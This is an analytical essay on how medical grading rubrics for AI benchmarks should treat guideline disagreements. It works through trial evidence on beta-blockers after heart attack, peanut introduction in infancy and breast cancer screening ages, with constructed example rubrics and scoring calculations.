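The 2025 guideline from the American College of Cardiology (ACC), the American Heart Association and three other societies recommends starting a beta-blocker within 24 hours for all patients without a contraindication, whatever their ejection fraction. The recommendation is Class 1, Level A, the highest grade on both scales. A separate American guideline on chronic heart disease suggests, much more weakly (Class 2b), that doctors reconsider the drug after a year if the ejection fraction is at least 50 percent and the patient has no other reason to take it. Cosentino and colleagues still gave these as the American position in a review published in late September 2026.

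The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) strongly recommends beta-blockers after a heart attack only for patients with an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less. Above that, its 2023 guideline rates routine use Class IIa, Level B, meaning it is reasonable. ESC still lists that guideline as its latest on heart attacks, but it changed its advice on heart failure in August 2026. The new heart failure guideline drops the mildly reduced category and counts any ejection fraction below 50 percent as reduced (ESC, 2026). Cosentino and colleagues report that it gives beta-blockers a Class I recommendation below 50 percent even for people in "pre-heart failure", who have a damaged heart but no symptoms yet. Many heart attack survivors with an ejection fraction of 45 percent would fit that description, so the European advice for them is now stronger than it was in 2023.

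Australia's 2025 guideline advises doctors to "consider withholding beta-blockers" if the patient's heart pumps normally, the coronary arteries have been reopened or bypassed, and the patient is taking the other drugs prescribed after a heart attack, according to *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* (Chapman, 2025). The Medical Republic's *Freshly hatched acute coronary syndrome guideline* explains that beta-blockers do not reduce deaths or heart attacks in such patients. *Australian Clinical Guideline for Diagnosing and Managing Acute Coronary Syndromes 2025* (Brieger, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes the guideline as the country's new clinical standard. An answer that withholds the drug from such a patient therefore departs from US guidance but follows Australia's.

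Timing explains part of the split. The European panel published before any of the large modern trials had reported. When the American panel published, only one had, and Rossello and colleagues say that the panel chose to wait for more evidence before changing a long-standing recommendation. Waiting was reasonable because a single trial can mislead. But the panel kept the recommendation at "Class 1, Level A" in the meantime, and a rubric author could not tell from that rating that the question was open.

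The grade also makes this line easy to miss, because anyone looking for convention criteria would sensibly start with lines that rest on weak recommendations. The old beta-blocker trials were good enough to earn Level A, but the grade doesn't show that they mostly enrolled patients treated in ways that doctors have since abandoned.

### Trials of starting the drug

All the modern trials were open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug. Each measured a composite outcome, which counts a patient as having an event if any one of several things happens. The hazard ratio is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it, so a value below 1 favors beta-blockers. Brackets show the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

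| Trial | Patients | Ejection fraction | Events counted | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI (2024) | 5,020 | 50% or more | Death, heart attack | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT (2025) | 8,505 | Above 40% | Death, heart attack, admission for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) | 5,574 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, stroke, heart failure, a further procedure on the arteries, dangerous rhythms | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |

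The first trial, REDUCE-AMI, used patient registries, mostly in Sweden, and assigned half the patients to metoprolol or bisoprolol, two common beta-blockers, and half to usual care without a beta-blocker. After a median of 3.5 years, the two groups' outcomes did not differ significantly. ACC's *Randomized Evaluation of Decreased Usage of Beta-Blockers After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2024) reports that beta-blockers were not associated with fewer deaths or heart attacks.

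REBOOT, the largest trial, ran at 109 hospitals in Spain and Italy, and a committee that did not know who was taking the drug reviewed the events. Over a median of 3.7 years, there were 22.5 events per 1,000 patient-years with beta-blockers and 21.7 without. Rossello and colleagues later split the results at the one-year mark, in case an early benefit had faded, and found no significant effect in either period. After the first year, patients on higher doses fared worse than patients on none, but the trial didn't assign doses at random, and doctors may have given higher doses to sicker patients.

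BETAMI-DANBLOCK, by contrast, found a benefit. Norwegian and Danish investigators had planned two separate trials but recruited slowly and merged them, using a shared outcome. Over a median of 3.5 years, 14.2 percent of patients on beta-blockers had an event, compared with 16.3 percent of the others. That is one event prevented for every 48 patients treated, according to ACC's *To β or Not to β*. Most of the difference came from fewer new heart attacks (5.0 percent against 6.7 percent). Death rates hardly differed, at 4.2 and 4.4 percent.

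The trialists then pooled their individual patient data in an analysis by Kristensen and colleagues, which covered the 17,801 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50 percent from the trials in the table and a small Japanese one, CAPITAL-RCT. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1 percent of patients on beta-blockers died or had a heart attack or heart failure, compared with 8.3 percent of the rest, a hazard ratio of 0.97 (0.87–1.07). Investigators from BETAMI-DANBLOCK, the one large trial that favored the drug, co-wrote the analysis, which concluded that beta-blockers made no difference in these patients.

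By contrast, among the 1,885 patients with ejection fractions between 40 and 49 percent, those on beta-blockers had fewer events. In *β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction* (2025), 106 of the 991 patients on beta-blockers had an event, compared with 129 of the 894 others, for a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.58–0.97). The interval comes close to 1, and Chapman notes that none of the three kinds of event showed a significant reduction on its own. Still, the effect was in the same direction in all four contributing trials, and a benefit makes sense in hearts that already pump less well.

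### Trials of stopping it

Many heart attack survivors have taken a beta-blocker for years, and a trial of starting the drug can't fully show whether they should stop. Two noninferiority trials tested stopping directly. In such a trial, investigators decide in advance how much worse stopping can be and still be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything worse.

In ABYSS, a French trial, 3,698 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 40 percent either continued or stopped beta-blockers, typically about three years after their heart attack. *Beta-Blocker Interruption or Continuation after Myocardial Infarction* (2024) reports that 23.8 percent of those who stopped died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized for a cardiovascular reason, compared with 21.1 percent of those who continued. The difference was 2.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from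 just above 0 to 5.5. Because the interval extended past 3 points, the largest increase the trial would accept, the trial failed to show that stopping was acceptable. Stopping did not seem to improve quality of life either, which weakens one of the main arguments for it.

Kristensen and colleagues read ABYSS more favorably. They point out that it showed no effect on death, heart attack, heart failure and stroke taken together, which suggests that most of the excess came from other hospital admissions. Those admissions matter to patients, but they are also among the events most easily influenced in an open-label trial, because a patient who knows he has stopped a heart drug may go to hospital sooner when his heart races.

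SMART-DECISION, a South Korean trial published in April 2026, enrolled 2,540 patients who had taken beta-blockers for at least a year. *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports death, another heart attack or hospitalization for heart failure in 58 patients who stopped the drug and 74 who continued. The hazard ratio for stopping was 0.80 (0.57–1.13). The upper limit was well below the trial's margin of 1.4, so stopping was noninferior to continuing. However, that margin allows up to 40 percent more events, and only 13 percent of the participants were women.

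### Why cardiologists still read the evidence differently

The trials conflict less than their headlines suggest. The intervals for all three trials in the table include values from 0.89 to 0.98, so a small benefit of that size would have been consistent with all three if they had counted the same events. When Kristensen and colleagues counted the same events across the trials, they attributed only about 20 percent of the variation between trials to real differences and the rest to chance.

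The trials' different outcome measures probably explain much of the remaining gap. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* emphasizes this explanation most, noting that BETAMI-DANBLOCK had the broadest outcome and that a smaller share of its patients had high blood pressure and diabetes. The drugs also differed. Nearly all treated patients in BETAMI-DANBLOCK took metoprolol, while 86 percent of those in REBOOT took bisoprolol, which has less evidence behind it after heart attacks. Kristensen and colleagues saw no clear difference between drugs, but the comparison is weak because doctors chose which drug to prescribe.

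The pooled result also leaves room for judgment. An interval of 0.87 to 1.07 rules out anything like the 23 percent reduction in deaths found in the old meta-analysis, but it allows a 13 percent reduction in events. Since 8.3 percent of untreated patients had an event, a reduction that large would spare about one patient in 90 over three and a half years, which some people would think worth taking a cheap daily pill for. Doctors who favor the drug can point out that heart attacks were somewhat less common with it (hazard ratio 0.89, 0.77–1.03), and those who don't can point out that deaths from heart disease were somewhat more common (1.26, 0.94–1.70), but neither difference is reliable. Between 11 and 18 percent of patients also switched groups during the first year, which would tend to shrink any real effect, good or bad.

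Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a doctor must show that a drug works before prescribing it for years, the evidence for patients with normal ejection fraction is insufficient. Beta-blockers can cause fatigue, dizziness, a slow pulse and sexual problems, and Rossello and colleagues add that taking them may make patients less likely to take their other pills reliably. If the burden is on whoever wants to change a treatment that once saved lives, ABYSS is a reason to be cautious about stopping. Johanne Silvain, who led the trial, said the team was "unable to show safety preservation", according to ESC (2024). Joo-Yong Hahn, the senior author of SMART-DECISION, told HMP Global Learning Network that routine, indefinite treatment "may not be necessary" for suitable patients, and that doctor and patient could decide together whether to stop.

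Investigators from the two 2025 trials also disagreed at first. In ACC's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI* (2025), a report from that year's European cardiology congress, Borja Ibáñez of REBOOT saw no evidence of benefit across the trial's population, while Eva Prescott of BETAMI-DANBLOCK called the drug's effects "clinically relevant" even in patients without a reduced ejection fraction. Both later co-authored the pooled analysis. The European society's congress held a debate on the question on August 31, 2026, listed as ESC's *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients* (2026). A speaker from the Madrid center that sponsored REBOOT took the side of giving up the drug in patients with preserved ejection fraction, and one from the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris took the opposing side.

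For a patient with a normal ejection fraction and no other reason to take a beta-blocker, withholding the drug is clearly a valid non-consensus answer by American standards. An expert can defend withholding it with randomized evidence, and a national guideline advises doctors to consider doing so. The case for withholding it was weaker in 2023, when it rested on observational studies and an argument about reperfusion. Prescribing the drug is defensible too. Withholding it is valid now, whether or not the American panel eventually drops its recommendation for these patients. Such a change would count as a medical reversal, in which better studies show that an established practice doesn't help or does harm.

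The same answer is much harder to defend at an ejection fraction of 45 percent, and it is wrong at 35 percent. It is also wrong for many patients with a normal ejection fraction, because they already need a beta-blocker for another condition, such as atrial fibrillation or uncontrolled blood pressure. About half the people screened for BETAMI and DANBLOCK were ineligible, mostly for this reason. A good answer must include a check for such conditions before the drug is withheld.

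### A constructed rubric

The following rubric is a constructed example and does not come from HealthBench. Suppose a doctor asks what a 62-year-old man should go home on after a first heart attack. A cardiologist has placed a stent, and his ejection fraction is 58 percent. His blood pressure and heart rhythm are normal, and he has no sign of heart failure. An author working from the 2025 American guideline might write these lines:

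| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends antiplatelet drugs, which keep clots from forming in the stent | +8 |
| Recommends a statin | +7 |
| Recommends a beta-blocker | +7 |
| Refers the patient to cardiac rehabilitation | +5 |
| Advises against a beta-blocker although the patient has no contraindication | −6 |

The positive lines add up to 27. A conventional answer that recommends all four treatments scores 27/27.

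A second answer recommends the antiplatelet drugs, the statin and rehabilitation. It advises against a beta-blocker because the man's ejection fraction is normal, he has no other need for the drug, and the pooled trials found no benefit in patients like him. It also mentions that the American guideline still recommends one. This answer earns 8 + 7 + 5 = 20 points and loses 6, for a score of 14/27, or 0.52.

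The rubric penalizes the same decision twice. The answer misses 7 points for not recommending the drug and loses 6 more for explaining that the man doesn't need it, a total of 13 out of 27. If it had left out beta-blockers altogether, it would have scored 20/27, or 0.74. Training on this score would therefore reward a model more for not mentioning the drug than for explaining why the man doesn't need it.

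Worse, the rubric scores an unsafe answer well above the reasoned one. An answer that recommends the beta-blocker, statin and rehabilitation but omits the antiplatelet drugs scores 19/27, or 0.70. Without those drugs, a clot can block a newly placed stent and kill the patient.

Both beta-blocker lines follow the American guideline, so an audit like the one by Kaul and Khurshid would have counted them as supported. A rubric writer using the European guideline might justifiably have kept the positive line and left out the penalty, since "reasonable" doesn't imply that the alternative is a mistake. That change alone would raise the reasoned answer's score from 0.52 to 0.74, though the answer would still score no better than one that omitted the drug.

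### Removing the contested lines

The simplest fix is to delete both beta-blocker lines. The maximum score falls to 20, and the conventional and reasoned answers both get full marks. This spares the author from taking a side and the grader from making a difficult judgment.

But with those lines deleted, the rubric no longer tests whether a model knows anything about beta-blockers. An answer gets full marks even if it never mentions them, or advises against them because "heart drugs are addictive". Almost any model will remember aspirin and a statin, so the decision about beta-blockers is one of the few parts of this case that takes any thought, and the part most likely to separate a good model from a mediocre one.

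Deleting a criterion also increases the weight of the others. In this example, the statin criterion rises from 26 to 35 percent of the maximum score, which is harmless. But in a benchmark with only two criteria per conversation, deleting one would make the whole score depend on the other.

The damage is greater if the author uses the same rubric for a class of questions, such as those about any patient leaving hospital after a heart attack. An answer that withholds a beta-blocker from a man with an ejection fraction of 35 percent would score 20/20, even though the drug reduces his risk of dying.

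### Accepting either course

The other repair replaces the two lines with one, also worth 7 points: "Recommends for or against a beta-blocker and gives a reason that fits the patient's ejection fraction and other conditions." The maximum stays at 27, and the reasoned answer gets full marks, as does the conventional one if it gives its reason. The table compares the three versions on a wider set of answers, all for the man with an ejection fraction of 58 percent.

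| Answer | Original | Lines deleted | Either course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes the drug, with a sound reason | 27/27 | 20/20 | 27/27 |
| Withholds the drug, with a sound reason | 14/27 | 20/20 | 27/27 |
| Withholds the drug, with a bad reason | 14/27 | 20/20 | 20/27 |
| Never mentions the drug | 20/27 | 20/20 | 20/27 |
| Prescribes the drug with a sound reason, forgets antiplatelet drugs | 19/27 | 12/20 | 19/27 |

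This version sorts the answers best, but it is harder to apply. With the original rubric, the grader only had to check whether the answer recommended a beta-blocker. Now the grader has to judge whether a reason is sound, which takes some of the medical knowledge the rubric was supposed to supply. A language model might accept a fluent paragraph citing trials that don't apply to the patient. If the man's ejection fraction were 35 percent and the answer recommended withholding the drug because "recent trials show no benefit", a careless grader would award it 27/27, but it would have scored 14/27 under the original rubric.

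The author can reduce that risk by specifying in the criterion that withholding the drug is acceptable only when the ejection fraction is 50 percent or more and the patient has no other indication for it, such as angina, an abnormal rhythm or uncontrolled blood pressure. The author could also restore the 6-point penalty for answers that advise against the drug at 40 percent or less. An answer that withheld it at 35 percent would then score 14/27 again. Between 41 and 49 percent, an answer that withheld the drug could lose the 7 points without the extra penalty, which seems about right for evidence that favors the drug but comes from fewer than 2,000 patients.

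Under the longer criterion, the terse but correct answer "start metoprolol" gets no marks, though it earned full marks for that line in the original rubric. The rubric writer could avoid this by asking for reasons only from answers that depart from the guideline. That exception would be defensible, since a doctor who follows a guideline can cite it, but the rubric would no longer test whether a model that prescribes the drug can explain why.

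The criterion must also cover hedged answers. "Some doctors prescribe a beta-blocker here and others don't" is true, but it doesn't answer the doctor's question about what to prescribe. The criterion above requires a recommendation for or against, so a strict grader would give that sentence no points. An answer that set out the evidence and recommended deciding with the patient would be harder to grade. It might be the best advice available at this ejection fraction, and the rubric writer would have to specify in the criterion whether it counts.

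Above all, the rubric's author has to know that the dispute exists. The 2025 American recommendation contains little sign of it, so an author who read only that guideline would have no reason to write anything except the original two lines. To find the dispute, the author would have to search recent trials or other countries' guidelines for each criterion that names a treatment. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, so its developers could do that search for only some of them.

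## Peanut avoidance in infancy: a completed reversal and the problem of hindsight

Cardiologists still disagree about beta-blockers, so nobody can yet say which answers later evidence will support. Pediatricians have settled a similar disagreement about peanuts. Under American guidance from 2000, parents of high-risk children were to keep peanut out of their children's diet until age three. Under new guidance in 2017, parents of high-risk babies were to introduce it as early as four to six months. Whether someone who recommended early peanut in 2001 deserved credit depends on what they could have known then.

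In a hypothetical case, a mother asks when her five-month-old, who has severe eczema and a brother with a peanut allergy, can first eat peanut. The answer to be scored is "start now".

### The advice of 2000

The American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to delay dairy until age one, eggs until two, and peanuts, nuts and fish until three. It also told nursing mothers to avoid peanuts and tree nuts. An infant counted as high-risk if a parent or sibling had a food allergy, according to Kusari, Han and Eichenfield (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*.

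The advice to delay peanuts rested on thin evidence. Kusari and colleagues write that it came from expert consensus, not clinical evidence. *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction*, which compares the statement with its successor, notes "no evidence presented" beside the delays. There were some indirect hints of a benefit. In one study from the 1990s, parents of children with peanut allergy more often recalled that the mother had eaten peanuts in pregnancy and that the child had eaten them early, but these parents may have tried harder to remember. A large New Zealand study linked early solid food with eczema. According to a reference text on Skyscape, infants who drank hypoallergenic formula and started allergenic foods late had less eczema than infants on unrestricted diets. But those infants differed in both formula and timing, so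 the result can't be attributed to the delay alone, and both findings concern eczema rather than peanut allergy.

The academy reasoned that children can grow up well without peanuts, so the possible benefit of avoiding them seemed worth the small inconvenience. That reasoning fails if avoiding peanuts makes the allergy more likely.

A rubric from 2001 might give 8 points for advising the mother to wait until her child is three, and deduct 6 for recommending peanut in infancy. An answer that told her to start now would earn none of the 8 points and lose 6. Both lines match the guidance of the time, so neither is an error. The academy's later report, *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease* (2008), calls the dietary advice of 2000 provisional, but the 8-point line doesn't show that the advice was uncertain.

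Whether "start now" was defensible in 2001 depends on the reason behind it. In 1999, two European societies had advised parents to avoid peanuts and tree nuts only until five months. A doctor could therefore have told the mother that the case for waiting three years was weak and that European specialists saw no need for it. That would have been a valid non-consensus answer. A doctor who said that early peanut would protect the baby had almost nothing to cite. No trial had tested the idea, and the weak studies available suggested the opposite. The second doctor was closer to the truth but was making a lucky guess. A grader can't tell which doctor wrote the answer if it gives no reason.

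### Withdrawal without a replacement

In January 2008, the academy withdrew its advice to delay allergenic foods. It found little evidence that holding back solid foods, including peanut, egg and fish, beyond four to six months of age prevents allergic disease. But it didn't tell parents to start peanut early, and it found too little data to show that any dietary measure after that age was protective. The American food allergy guidelines of 2010 took much the same position. *Primary prevention allergic disease through nutrition* (2013) noted that there were still no formal recommendations on how and when to introduce the main allergenic foods, and offered some.

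A rubric that followed the guidance in 2009 would have dropped both of the old criteria. It might have rewarded an answer for saying that delay has no proven benefit. An answer that advised starting now would have neither gained nor lost points. A doctor who still advised waiting until age three would have been departing from guidance.

Later in 2008, researchers in London published a comparison of Jewish children in Britain and Israel. *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015), the report of their later trial, describes this comparison. Peanut allergy was ten times as common among the British children, although the two groups had similar ancestry. Israeli babies usually began eating peanut at about seven months, often as a puffed maize snack called Bamba, while British babies typically ate none in their first year.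 After this comparison, a doctor could defend the claim, with low certainty, that eating peanut early might protect a child. It was still premature to claim that it does, because British and Israeli childhoods differ in many other ways.

The London group began enrolling babies in its trial in December 2006, a year before the American academy changed its advice. A British research ethics committee had approved the plan to feed peanut to high-risk infants. Such committees normally look for signs that informed people consider the question open, so the approval is some evidence that early peanut was already a respectable hypothesis. However, the investigators fed each baby the first peanut under medical supervision, and a hypothesis worth testing in that way isn't yet good advice for a mother at home.

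### The LEAP trial

The LEAP (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy) trial enrolled 640 infants between 4 and 11 months old who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. Each had a skin-prick test, in which a clinician pricks peanut extract into the skin and measures any raised bump, or wheal. Of the 834 infants screened, the investigators excluded 76 whose wheals were larger than 4 millimeters because they were probably already allergic. They sorted the enrolled infants into those with no wheal and those with a wheal of 1 to 4 millimeters, then randomly assigned infants within each group to eat peanut or avoid it until age five.

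Infants in the eating group first ate a test portion at the clinic. Seven of the 319 reacted, mostly with skin symptoms, and the investigators told their parents not to feed them peanut. The investigators still counted these children in the eating group, because dropping them would have made eating peanut early look more effective than it was. The others ate at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, spread over three or more meals. At age five, nearly all the children ate peanut at the clinic to test whether they were allergic.

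The last row and the last column come from *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, a statement published after the trial.

| Skin test at entry | Children | Allergic at five after avoiding | Allergic at five after eating | Children who must eat peanut to prevent one allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wheal | 530 | 13.7% | 1.9% | 8.5 |
| Wheal of 1–4 mm | 98 | 35.3% | 10.6% | 4 |
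| All | 628 | 17.2% | 3.2% | 7.1 |

Few preventive measures work this well. The result for children with a small wheal is less precise (the confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.9 to 43.3 percentage points). It still matters because these children's immune systems had already begun to respond to peanut, and a cautious doctor would have been especially reluctant to feed it to them.

The trial had no placebo, so parents knew which group their child was in. Du Toit and colleagues consider this its main weakness, but parents' expectations can't easily change how a child reacts to peanut at the clinic. Dust samples from the children's beds showed that most families had followed instructions. The median was 91 micrograms of peanut per gram of dust in the eating group and 4 in the avoiding group. In a follow-up called LEAP-On, all the children avoided peanut for a year. At the end,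 4.8 percent of those who had eaten peanut during the trial were allergic, compared with 18.6 percent of those who had avoided it.

LEAP defined high risk by the infant's own eczema or egg allergy, whereas the 2000 advice had defined it by a family history of allergy. The baby in the constructed question meets both definitions. LEAP is only indirect evidence for a baby who has an allergic brother but no eczema or egg allergy.

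In the spring of 2015, a rubric based on the 2010 guidelines would still have given "start now" no credit, even though a large randomized trial supported it by then. An answer that withholds beta-blockers because of recent trials is in a similar position today. The peanut guidance changed quickly. The American Academy of Pediatrics endorsed early introduction for high-risk infants in 2015, according to its *AAP clinical report highlights early introduction of peanut based foods*.

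### The 2017 guidelines and what followed

Togias, Cooper and colleagues published the formal American guidelines, *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*, in January 2017. Under these guidelines, infants with severe eczema or egg allergy should start peanut as early as four to six months, and doctors should strongly consider a blood or skin test first. Infants with milder eczema should start at around six months. Those with no eczema or food allergy can start whenever it suits the family's habits, once they are old enough for solids. If a skin test produces a wheal of up to 2 millimeters, parents can start peanut at home. At 3 to 7 millimeters, a specialist should supervise the first feeding, and at 8 or more a specialist should take over, because the child is probably allergic.

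A faithful rubric from 2018 might give 8 points for recommending peanut at this age and 6 for considering a test first. "Start now" would score 8/14, or 0.57, so even after the reversal, the answer that looks right in hindsight would lose points for leaving out a safety step. About one in eleven infants screened for LEAP had a skin reaction so large that the investigators would not feed them peanut.

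Diagnoses of peanut allergy have since fallen. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) used health records from a network of American pediatric practices. Among children who entered the data between 2012 and 2014, 0.79 percent were diagnosed with peanut allergy by age three, compared with 0.45 percent of those who entered between February 2017 and January 2019. For food allergies of all kinds, the share fell from 1.46 to 0.93 percent, or about one fewer child in every 190.

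The guidelines probably caused only part of the decline in peanut allergy, and the case for early peanut introduction still rests mainly on LEAP. Milk allergy fell by about the same proportion, although the 2017 advice concerned peanut. It went from 0.38 to 0.21 percent, according to Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025), and an editorial published with the study could not explain the drop. Doctors may have changed how they diagnose food allergy, and an outside comment in HCPLive (2025) recommends checking the trend with allergy tests and food challenges. Many pediatricians were also slow to adopt the guidelines. *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines* (Gupta, Bilaver and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,781 pediatricians and found that 93 percent knew the guidelines, but only 29 percent of those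 followed them fully.

### Why the reversal doesn't vindicate every early dissenter

If ten advisers in 2001 each rejected a different guideline for no particular reason, and a trial years later overturned one of those guidelines, the adviser who had rejected it would look farsighted but would have reasoned no better than the other nine. A benchmark that gave credit for later vindication would reward this adviser for luck, and a model trained on such scores would learn to reject guidelines without learning when to do so.

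Scoring by later results would also unfairly penalize good answers that turn out wrong. Suppose a doctor told a mother in 2009 that early peanut might lower her baby's risk, but that nobody had yet tested this. That advice would have been sound even if LEAP had later found no difference between the two groups, because the British and Israeli figures supported it when she asked.

The reversal shows, at least for babies like those in LEAP, that waiting was the worse course and that a rubric requiring it steered answers toward harm. But not every answer the rubric marked down deserved a higher score. A doctor who pointed to the missing evidence and the milder European advice deserved one, while a doctor who promised in 2001 that early peanut would protect a baby did not, because the same confidence in a different hunch could have hurt a child.

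Anyone regrading an old answer would have to rely only on sources that predate it. This is hard for people and perhaps harder for language models, since a model trained on recent medical literature can't easily set LEAP aside. A criterion could help by including the evidence that would have justified a departure at the time. For 2001, it might read: "Recommends waiting until age three, or explains that the evidence for waiting is weak and that other specialist bodies advise a much shorter delay." An answer that only said "start now" would still fail, and so would one that promised protection, but the reasoned answer would pass.

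### How often trials overturn established practice

If reversals were very rare, rubric authors could reasonably ignore them. Two large surveys are the usual source for how common they are.

In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested a practice already in use. In 146 of the 363, or 40 percent, the practice turned out no better than a lesser treatment, which they call a reversal. Another 138 reaffirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

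Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), some of whom had worked on the first survey, published a broader one, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They searched *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices. Of these, 1,644 tested established practices, and 415 of those looked like reversals. The researchers dropped 19 that systematic reviews contradicted, leaving 396, or 24 percent of the trials of established practices.

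The share of reversals depends heavily on which journals are sampled. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices (13 percent) in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

Some of the counted reversals are also weaker than the word "reversal" suggests. Herrera-Perez and colleagues generally treated a trial as negative if it failed to show that the practice was better, which isn't the same as showing that it doesn't work. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396, were inconclusive on 109, and didn't exist for the other 78. A practice could count as established even if doctors used it only occasionally. The survey also counted trials rather than separate practices, and two of the 20 examples it summarizes concern the same operation, coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart.

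The larger problem is that researchers choose what to test. Trials are expensive, and few people would fund or volunteer for one if everyone was sure of the answer. For example, no one randomly assigns children with type 1 diabetes to go without insulin. Journal editors then choose which results to publish, and a reversal makes a more attractive article than a confirmation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 practices are unsound, and researchers test the 100 they doubt most, including 40 of the unsound ones. The trials would overturn 40 percent of the tested practices, although only 5 percent of all practices are unsound.

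The true share could also be higher than people suppose, because a trial can't overturn a practice that nobody has tested. The advice to delay peanut stood for eight years without a trial behind it, and the academy withdrew it before any trial had reported results. So the surveys show that medicine has overturned hundreds of accepted practices, or close to that many, but not what fraction of today's practices are wrong. They are even weaker evidence about rubrics, since many rubric criteria aren't about treatment.

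### A hypothetical calculation on departures

Even knowing how often conventions are wrong wouldn't settle whether rubrics should credit departures from them. Suppose a rubric covers 100 conventions, 10 of them unsound, and a model departs from 10 of the 100.

A model that picks its departures at random will be right in 10 percent of them, so on average it makes one good departure and nine bad ones. A second model weighs the evidence well enough to be right in 60 percent, which gives six good departures and four bad ones. Let *b* be the benefit to patients of a good departure, *h* the harm of a bad one, and *p* the share that are good. Compared with following every convention, the net effect of ten departures is

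$$10\,[\,p\,b - (1-p)\,h\,]$$

The table sets *b* at 1 and varies the harm.

| Harm of a bad departure | Random model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 | +5.6 |
| 1 | −8 | +2 |
| 3 | −26 | −6 |

If bad departures do little damage, even the random model does slightly more good than harm. If a bad departure does as much harm as a good one does good, a rubric that penalizes every departure protects patients from the random model but deprives them of two units of benefit from the selective one. If a bad departure does three times as much harm as a good one does good, patients are better off when both models follow the conventions, even though the selective model is right more often than not.

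A departure from the standard of care breaks even when *p*, the probability that it is right, equals *h*/(*b* + *h*), where *h* is the harm if it is wrong and *b* is the benefit if it is right. If harm and benefit are equal, the model must be right half the time. If the harm is three times the benefit, it must be right 75 percent of the time, and if the harm is ten times the benefit, 91 percent. A rubric author could therefore be generous about a cheap pill of doubtful value and much stricter about feeding peanut to a baby who may already be allergic. Being stricter would mean requiring better evidence before giving credit, since a departure supported by a good randomized trial is much more likely to be right than one supported only by a plausible mechanism.

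The calculation assumes that someone knows which conventions are unsound. A grader doesn't, and can only judge the reasons in the answer. A developer also doesn't know in advance whether 10 percent or 60 percent of a model's departures from the standard of care are right. Settled controversies such as peanut avoidance are a poor test, because a current model's training data includes how they ended. A fairer test would record a model's departures on questions that trials are still investigating, then check them against the results.

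## Breast cancer screening: guideline bodies that read the same evidence differently

Doctors have argued for about two decades over when women should start having mammograms, the X-rays that can find breast cancer before it causes symptoms. No trial has ended the argument, whereas the LEAP trial changed the advice on peanuts within two years. The main guideline bodies share most of their evidence but recommend different schedules, so a rubric based on one body's guideline will penalize answers that follow another's.

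### The schedules in force

Four American bodies matter most here. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an independent panel that advises on preventive care. The American Cancer Society (ACS) is a charity. The American College of Radiology (ACR) represents the doctors who read mammograms, and the American College of Physicians (ACP) represents specialists in internal medicine. In Britain, the National Health Service (NHS) runs a single programme that invites women by letter.

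The table gives the guideline bodies' advice, as of December 2026, for women at average risk. According to The ASCO Post, ACP counts women as average risk if they have never had breast cancer or a high-risk lesion, carry no known mutation such as BRCA1, have no other familial syndrome and did not receive high-dose radiation to the chest when young.

| Body | Starting age | Interval | Stopping age |
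|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF (2024) | 40 | Two years | 74; evidence insufficient from 75 |
| ACS (2015) | 45, or 40 if the woman wishes | One year to age 54, then two years, or one if she prefers | None while she is in good health and likely to live ten more years |
| ACR (2023) | 40 | One year | None unless serious illness limits her life expectancy |
| ACP (2026) | 50, or 40 if she prefers after a discussion | Two years | Discuss stopping at 75 |
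| NHS | 50 to 53 | Three years | Invitations end at 71 |

A woman who followed the radiologists' advice from age 40 to 74 would have 35 mammograms. She would have 18 under the task force's schedule and about seven under the British programme.

### Why the advice differs

The guideline bodies are all extrapolating from old trials. *WISDOM Randomized Trial Comparing Risk-Based Versus Annual Breast Cancer Screening* notes that there have been no large trials of mammography since the 1980s and 1990s, although treatment has improved a great deal since. Better treatment could make early detection less valuable, because doctors can now cure some cancers they find late, or more valuable, if the new drugs work best on small tumors.

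The task force has also changed its own recommendation. In 2016 it recommended mammograms every two years from age 50 and left earlier screening to the individual. Its chairman, Albert Siu, said that women who valued the potential benefit more than the potential harms might choose to start in their forties, according to Healio's *USPSTF breast cancer screening recommendations remain unchanged despite controversy* (2016). USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) lowered the starting age to 40 for everyone at average risk.

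NEJM Clinician attributes the change to rising rates of breast cancer in younger women and to new modeling. Among women in their forties, new cases rose only about 4 percent, from 154.1 per 100,000 in 1999 to 160.5 in 2018. A small change in the evidence can change a panel's recommendation if the benefits and harms were already closely balanced.

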